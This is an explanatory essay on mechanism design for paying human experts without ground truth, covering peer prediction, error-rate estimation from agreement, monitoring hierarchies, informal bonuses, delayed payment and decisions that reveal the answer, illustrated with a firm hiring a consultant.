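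The firm can score an expert's report against a colleague's report, a method called peer prediction that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. The firm first works out how likely the colleague is to find "profitable" given each possible finding by the expert. Here, the chance is 44.7% if the expert finds "profitable" and 33.9% if the expert finds "unprofitable". The firm then treats the expert's report as the corresponding forecast and applies the Brier score to it, using the colleague's report as the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews peer prediction along with more than two dozen similar schemes.

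| Report | Colleague reports "profitable" | Colleague reports "unprofitable" |
|---|---|---|
| "Profitable" | 0.695 | 0.800 |
| "Unprofitable" | 0.563 | 0.885 |

If the colleague is honest, the consultant therefore does best by being honest too. She can't choose the column, so the firm can subtract 0.563 from the first column and 0.800 from the second without changing her incentives. This leaves a bonus for agreement that is about 1.54 times as large for "profitable" as for "unprofitable". The larger bonus makes up for agreement on "profitable" being rarer.

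But the consultants could skip the research and both give the same report every time. If the bonuses are 1.54 and 1, each consultant earns 1.54 when both always report "profitable" and 1 when both always report "unprofitable". Honest consultants average only 0.67, before paying for their research. Both arrangements without research are equilibria, because neither consultant gains by changing alone.

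Azrieli shows that no contract based only on reports can rule out every equilibrium in which the experts don't work. If the other experts' reports don't depend on the state, learning about the state doesn't help the remaining expert predict them, so that expert has no reason to work either.

The principal can still make laziness less attractive than work. In Azrieli's example, the two answers are equally likely to be correct, two experts can each become 75% accurate at a cost of 0.625, and each gets 10 if their reports agree. Each earns 5.625 on average by working honestly, but 10 if both always give the same answer without working. The principal then adds a third option, to pass. The first expert gets slightly more than 10 for passing when the second reports "profitable", and the second gets slightly more than 10 for passing when the first reports "unprofitable". Always giving the same answer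 is no longer an equilibrium, because one of the two would rather pass. The best remaining lazy equilibrium is to guess at random, which earns each about 5, so honest work pays more. This solution assumes that the experts can follow the payment table and will settle on the equilibrium that pays them most.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Peer prediction also requires the firm to know how often its consultants err. Liu and Chen showed how to estimate this from the reports when there are many similar tasks. The firm gives each task to three randomly chosen experts and measures how often one expert reports "profitable", how often two both do, and how often all three do. These three frequencies are enough to estimate the error rates.

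Suppose 40% of products are profitable, and the experts report "profitable" for 80% of the profitable ones and 10% of the others. The frequencies are then

one report: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

two reports: 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.262

three reports: 0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.2054.

The firm sees only the results on the right. Call them m₁, m₂ and m₃. The sum of the two unknown reporting rates is

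(m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) = 0.9,

and their product is

(m₁m₃ − m₂²)/(m₂ − m₁²) = 0.08.

The only two numbers with that sum and product are 0.8 and 0.1. The firm still can't tell which rate belongs to profitable products, because the frequencies would be the same if 60% of products were profitable and experts reported the opposite of what they found. It therefore also needs to know whether more or less than half of the products are profitable.

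The firm can now treat a colleague's report as a noisy signal with known error rates and apply the surrogate score. If everyone always reports "profitable", all three frequencies equal 1 and the estimated rates show that the reports carry no information. Everyone then gets zero, so nobody gains or loses by being lazy.

The method assumes that each expert has the same error rates and follows the same reporting strategy on every task. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so it would overrate consultants who all measure a product's popularity at launch, as the regional sales figures do.

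Liu and Chen tried the method on seven existing sets of human judgements, about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The table gives four of the seven results. Each pair of numbers shows how often the experts missed a "yes" and how often they wrongly answered "yes".

| Questions | True error rates | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals (second set) | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 |
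| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 |
| Art prices (second set) | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 |

The estimates are good for capitals and art prices, even though people wrongly called most of the cheaper artworks expensive. They are too optimistic for the other two. On general knowledge, the true error rates add up to 0.94, so the answers were barely informative, but the estimated rates add up to only 0.66. The surrogate score divides by one minus this sum, so it would correct for noise by a factor of about 3 instead of about 17.

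In a forecasting competition with over 1,000 people and more than 100 geopolitical questions, the estimated scores were close to people's Brier scores once the outcomes were known. These tests suggest that the method can help identify good forecasters. But they rescored answers people had already given, so they can't show whether paying people based on the estimated scores would make anyone work harder.

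### What people do when paid on each other's answers

Laboratory tests of peer prediction are discouraging. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), which Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple version repeatedly and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more than honest ones. Workers on a flat fee told the truth more often. The design somewhat favoured the flat fee, because the workers already had the information and honesty took no effort.

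A simpler approach, proxy scoring, compares each report with the average or median of many reports. The crowd's estimate is usually better than a single person's, so someone who believes this has a reason to report what they think is true. But an expert who knows something the crowd doesn't may withhold it. In Lehmann's example, a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will label it only "lynx" if the reward depends on matching other people.

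The evidence on proxy scoring is mixed. Atanasov and colleagues found that it made forecasts of unlikely events more accurate than flat pay did, and that the improvement was about as large as with a Brier score on the real outcomes. Court and colleagues (2018) paid people to predict the box-office revenues of Australian films, based on how close they came to the median answer. Their predictions beat random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions where their pay depended on the real outcomes. Lehmann points out that those other questions may have been easier and that it is unclear how well the participants understood the payment rule, so we can't tell from the study how much the proxy reduced accuracy.

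Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what another group will say. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 online participants ten forecasting tasks. Participants paid for matching a team of proven forecasters were clearly more accurate than those on flat pay. They were slightly less accurate than participants paid according to real outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant. These two groups also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as each other. The participants probably assumed that the team would be close to the truth, so the experiment provides little evidence about two ordinary groups predicting each other.

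Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) come closest to the consultant's problem, because their participants had to work for information. Each had to decide which of two boxes was the right one, and could first do unpaid tasks, each of which let them draw a marble from that box. People did the most tasks when they were betting on the right box, fewer when they were betting on other people's answers, and fewest on flat pay. Those who did more tasks also answered more accurately. This is direct evidence that paying on other people's answers can motivate research, though less well than paying on the truth.

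Lehmann does not yet recommend any of these schemes for practical use, mainly because people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. Most tests of a well-known alternative, the Bayesian truth serum, told participants that honesty would pay best without showing them the formula. This often worked, but it tests only whether people believe the claim.

### Who should check whom

The lazy equilibria exist because each expert's incentive to work depends on the others working. The firm can eliminate these equilibria by tying one expert's incentive to something that doesn't depend on the others' work. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for the cheapest contracts under which working is the only outcome that rational people could reach.

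In the model, tasks lie along a line, and each has a hidden answer, A or B. The closer two tasks are, the more likely they are to have the same answer. Someone, such as a lead engineer, already knows the answer to the task at one end of the line. An expert who works on a task learns its answer for certain, at a cost of c. Knowing that answer also helps in judging reports on nearby tasks. An expert who shirks can report anything.

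Suppose neighbouring tasks have the same answer 75% of the time. The near expert's task is one step from the principal's, and the far expert's is two steps away, so the answer to the far task matches the answer to the principal's 62.5% of the time.

| Arrangement | Near expert's pay | Far expert's pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal checks both | 3c | 5c | 8c |
| Principal checks far expert, both check near expert | 2.25c | 5c | 7.25c |
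| Principal checks near expert, near expert checks far expert | 3c | 3c | 6c |
| As in the row above, but the far expert also helps to check the near one | 2.25c | 3c | 5.25c |

The last arrangement is the cheapest, but it isn't safe, because both experts might shirk. If the far expert guesses, working earns the near expert only half of what it costs, and if the near expert guesses, the far expert gains nothing by working. In the 6c arrangement, the near expert works whatever the far expert does, because only the principal's own knowledge affects the near expert's pay. The far expert can predict this and works too, provided both bonuses are slightly above the minimum. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that such a chain is the cheapest safe arrangement for any number of experts.

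The firm can start a chain with its sales data in the same way. If it pays the first consultant based on the data, which are 70% accurate, and the second for agreeing with the first, it spends 6.69c in total. That is 1.56c more than when the two consultants only check each other, but it removes the risk that neither works.

Chains also affect which tasks the principal hands out. The organisation learns more from tasks that are far apart, but the experts are then harder to check, so the principal chooses tasks too close to what it already knows. Assigning tasks randomly and in secret can reduce this problem. If each expert thinks there is a small chance that someone else has a closely related task, and that they would get a large bonus if their reports agreed, the principal can spread the tasks out most of the time.

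None of this works if the experts' findings are unrelated. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing manager who knows about demand and a production manager who knows about costs. Neither manager's report helps predict the other's. The chief executive in the model doesn't pay for reports, and the managers care about the decision itself because they favour a launch more than she does.

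In one example, each of two managers has a finding of −1, 0 or 1, with equal chances. A launch is worth the sum of the two findings to the chief executive and 3 more than that to each manager, so both managers always want to launch. She can still learn something from their reports if she rejects the product when the total is below 0, launches when it is exactly 0, and launches only a third of the time when it is above 0. A manager who exaggerates then risks pushing the total above 0, where a launch is less likely. Under this rule honesty is a best response, and she gains 4/27 on average, compared with nothing if she ignores the managers and 4/9 if she knew both findings.

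### Promises that no court can enforce

The firm may know that the consultant was right long before it can prove it. After a few months, the firm and the consultant might both see from customers' behaviour that the product will last, although neither could convince a judge. In that case, the firm can promise an informal bonus, which it will keep paying only if it wants the consultant to trust it next time.

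George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed promises of informal bonuses in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). They found that a formal measure can either support an informal bonus or make it impossible.

The consultant's case shows how the second can happen. Suppose the firm has a new factory decision each period, and the advice is worth 5c each time. It promises 2.5c for a correct report, so it pays 2.25c on average and keeps 2.75c. Breaking the promise once would save it 2.5c, but the consultant would then work only under a formal contract. The firm keeps its word if the profits it would lose are worth at least 2.5c today. Whether they are depends on the interest rate between projects, which should allow for the chance that there is no next project.

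| Accuracy of the sales data | Profit per project from a formal contract | Highest interest rate at which the firm keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (the firm hires nobody) | 110% |
| 70% | 0.88c | 75% |
| 80% | 1.92c | 33% |
| 90% | 2.44c | 12.5% |

Better data make the firm's promise of an informal bonus less credible, because the firm has less to lose by breaking it. At an interest rate of 20%, raising the data's accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers the firm's profit from 2.75c to 2.44c, because the consultant no longer believes the firm will pay the informal bonus. Replacing part of the promise with a formal bonus doesn't help, since it reduces the firm's temptation to break the promise and its loss from doing so in the same proportion.

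A formal measure helps when it covers part of the job but isn't much use alone. Suppose a study consists of interviews and analysis, each costing the consultant 500, and is worth 1,250 to the firm if she does both and nothing otherwise. The firm can see whether she did each part, but can prove only the interviews. If it relies entirely on trust, it has to promise her 1,000 to protect a profit of 250 per study, and it has reason to keep that promise at interest rates up to 25%. If it pays for the interviews by contract, the promise falls to 500 and the limit rises to 50%. The contract doesn't give the firm a better alternative to keeping its promise, because interviews without analysis are worthless.

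The consultant also has to see the truth. If only the firm can tell whether she was right, it can withhold the bonus and claim her report was one of the 10% that were wrong.

### Waiting for the truth

If long-run profits eventually become provable, the firm could wait and pay then. The research would cost it 2.25c on average if waiting added no cost, but the consultant may need the money sooner than the firm does. Suppose she discounts future pay at 15% a year and the firm at 5%. Each year's delay then multiplies the firm's cost, in today's money, by 1.15/1.05, or about 1.095.

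The firm doesn't have to choose between paying at once and waiting for certainty. In this example, the sales data gradually become more reliable.

| When the firm pays | Accuracy of the signal | Average cost without discounting | Cost in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70% | 4.13c | 4.32c |
| 2 years | 80% | 3.08c | 3.70c |
| 5 years | 90% | 2.56c | 4.04c |
| 10 years | 100% | 2.25c | 5.59c |

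The best time to pay is after two years. Waiting ten years would cost more than the factory advice is worth. If both sides discounted the future at the same rate, the firm should wait for the truth. If the consultant is desperate for cash, the firm should pay based on whatever data arrive first.

Delaying payment until the answer is known fails completely when the answer determines whether anyone gets paid. Lehmann gives the example of an expert who estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm can't pay after a bankruptcy, the expert earns most by reporting a risk of zero, whatever the evidence.

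### Decisions that reveal the answer

So far we have assumed that the firm learns the truth, or some signal of it, whatever it does. But if the consultant advises against a product and the firm drops it, nobody finds out whether it would have sold. *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem* (Zermeño Vallés, 2012) shows that the need to motivate an expert can then change which decisions the principal should make.

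Suppose profits can be proved soon after a launch, but nothing is learned about a rejected product. The firm must then pay the consultant a fixed sum, w, for advising against a launch. For advising in favour, it pays her b if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails. With even odds of success and 90% accurate research, a consultant who does no research can earn w by always advising against, or b/2 on average by always advising in favour. For research to earn her c more on average than either, the firm has to set b = 5c and w = 2.5c. It then pays 3.5c on average, compared with 2.25c if it always learned whether the product was profitable.

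Suppose the firm can run a small pilot of each product that the consultant rejects. The pilot reveals whether she was right, so the firm can pay 2.5c for a correct report of either kind and save an average of 1.25c per product. Half of the products need a pilot, so pilots are worth running if each loses less than 2.5c, even though the firm expects the piloted products to fail.

Zermeño Vallés proves that, if the contract can offer the expert a choice of payment schemes, the principal may benefit from launching some products that look slightly unprofitable to learn the truth about them. Under such a contract, the principal gains nothing by rejecting products that look profitable.

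If the truth comes out whatever is decided, there is no reason to distort the decision. A gambler who hires a basketball expert will see who wins whichever team he backs. The expert can advise a bet on the Celtics while choosing to be paid only if the Lakers win, which makes sense if the Celtics will probably lose but the odds on them are generous. Contracts that tie the payment scheme to the decision don't allow this, so they almost always lead to worse decisions.

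The firm could save more by piloting only one rejected product in ten, chosen at random, and paying 25c when a pilot proves the consultant right. As with other kinds of monitoring, the firm would have to commit to the pilots in advance, which is why Zermeño Vallés leaves random decisions out of the main model.
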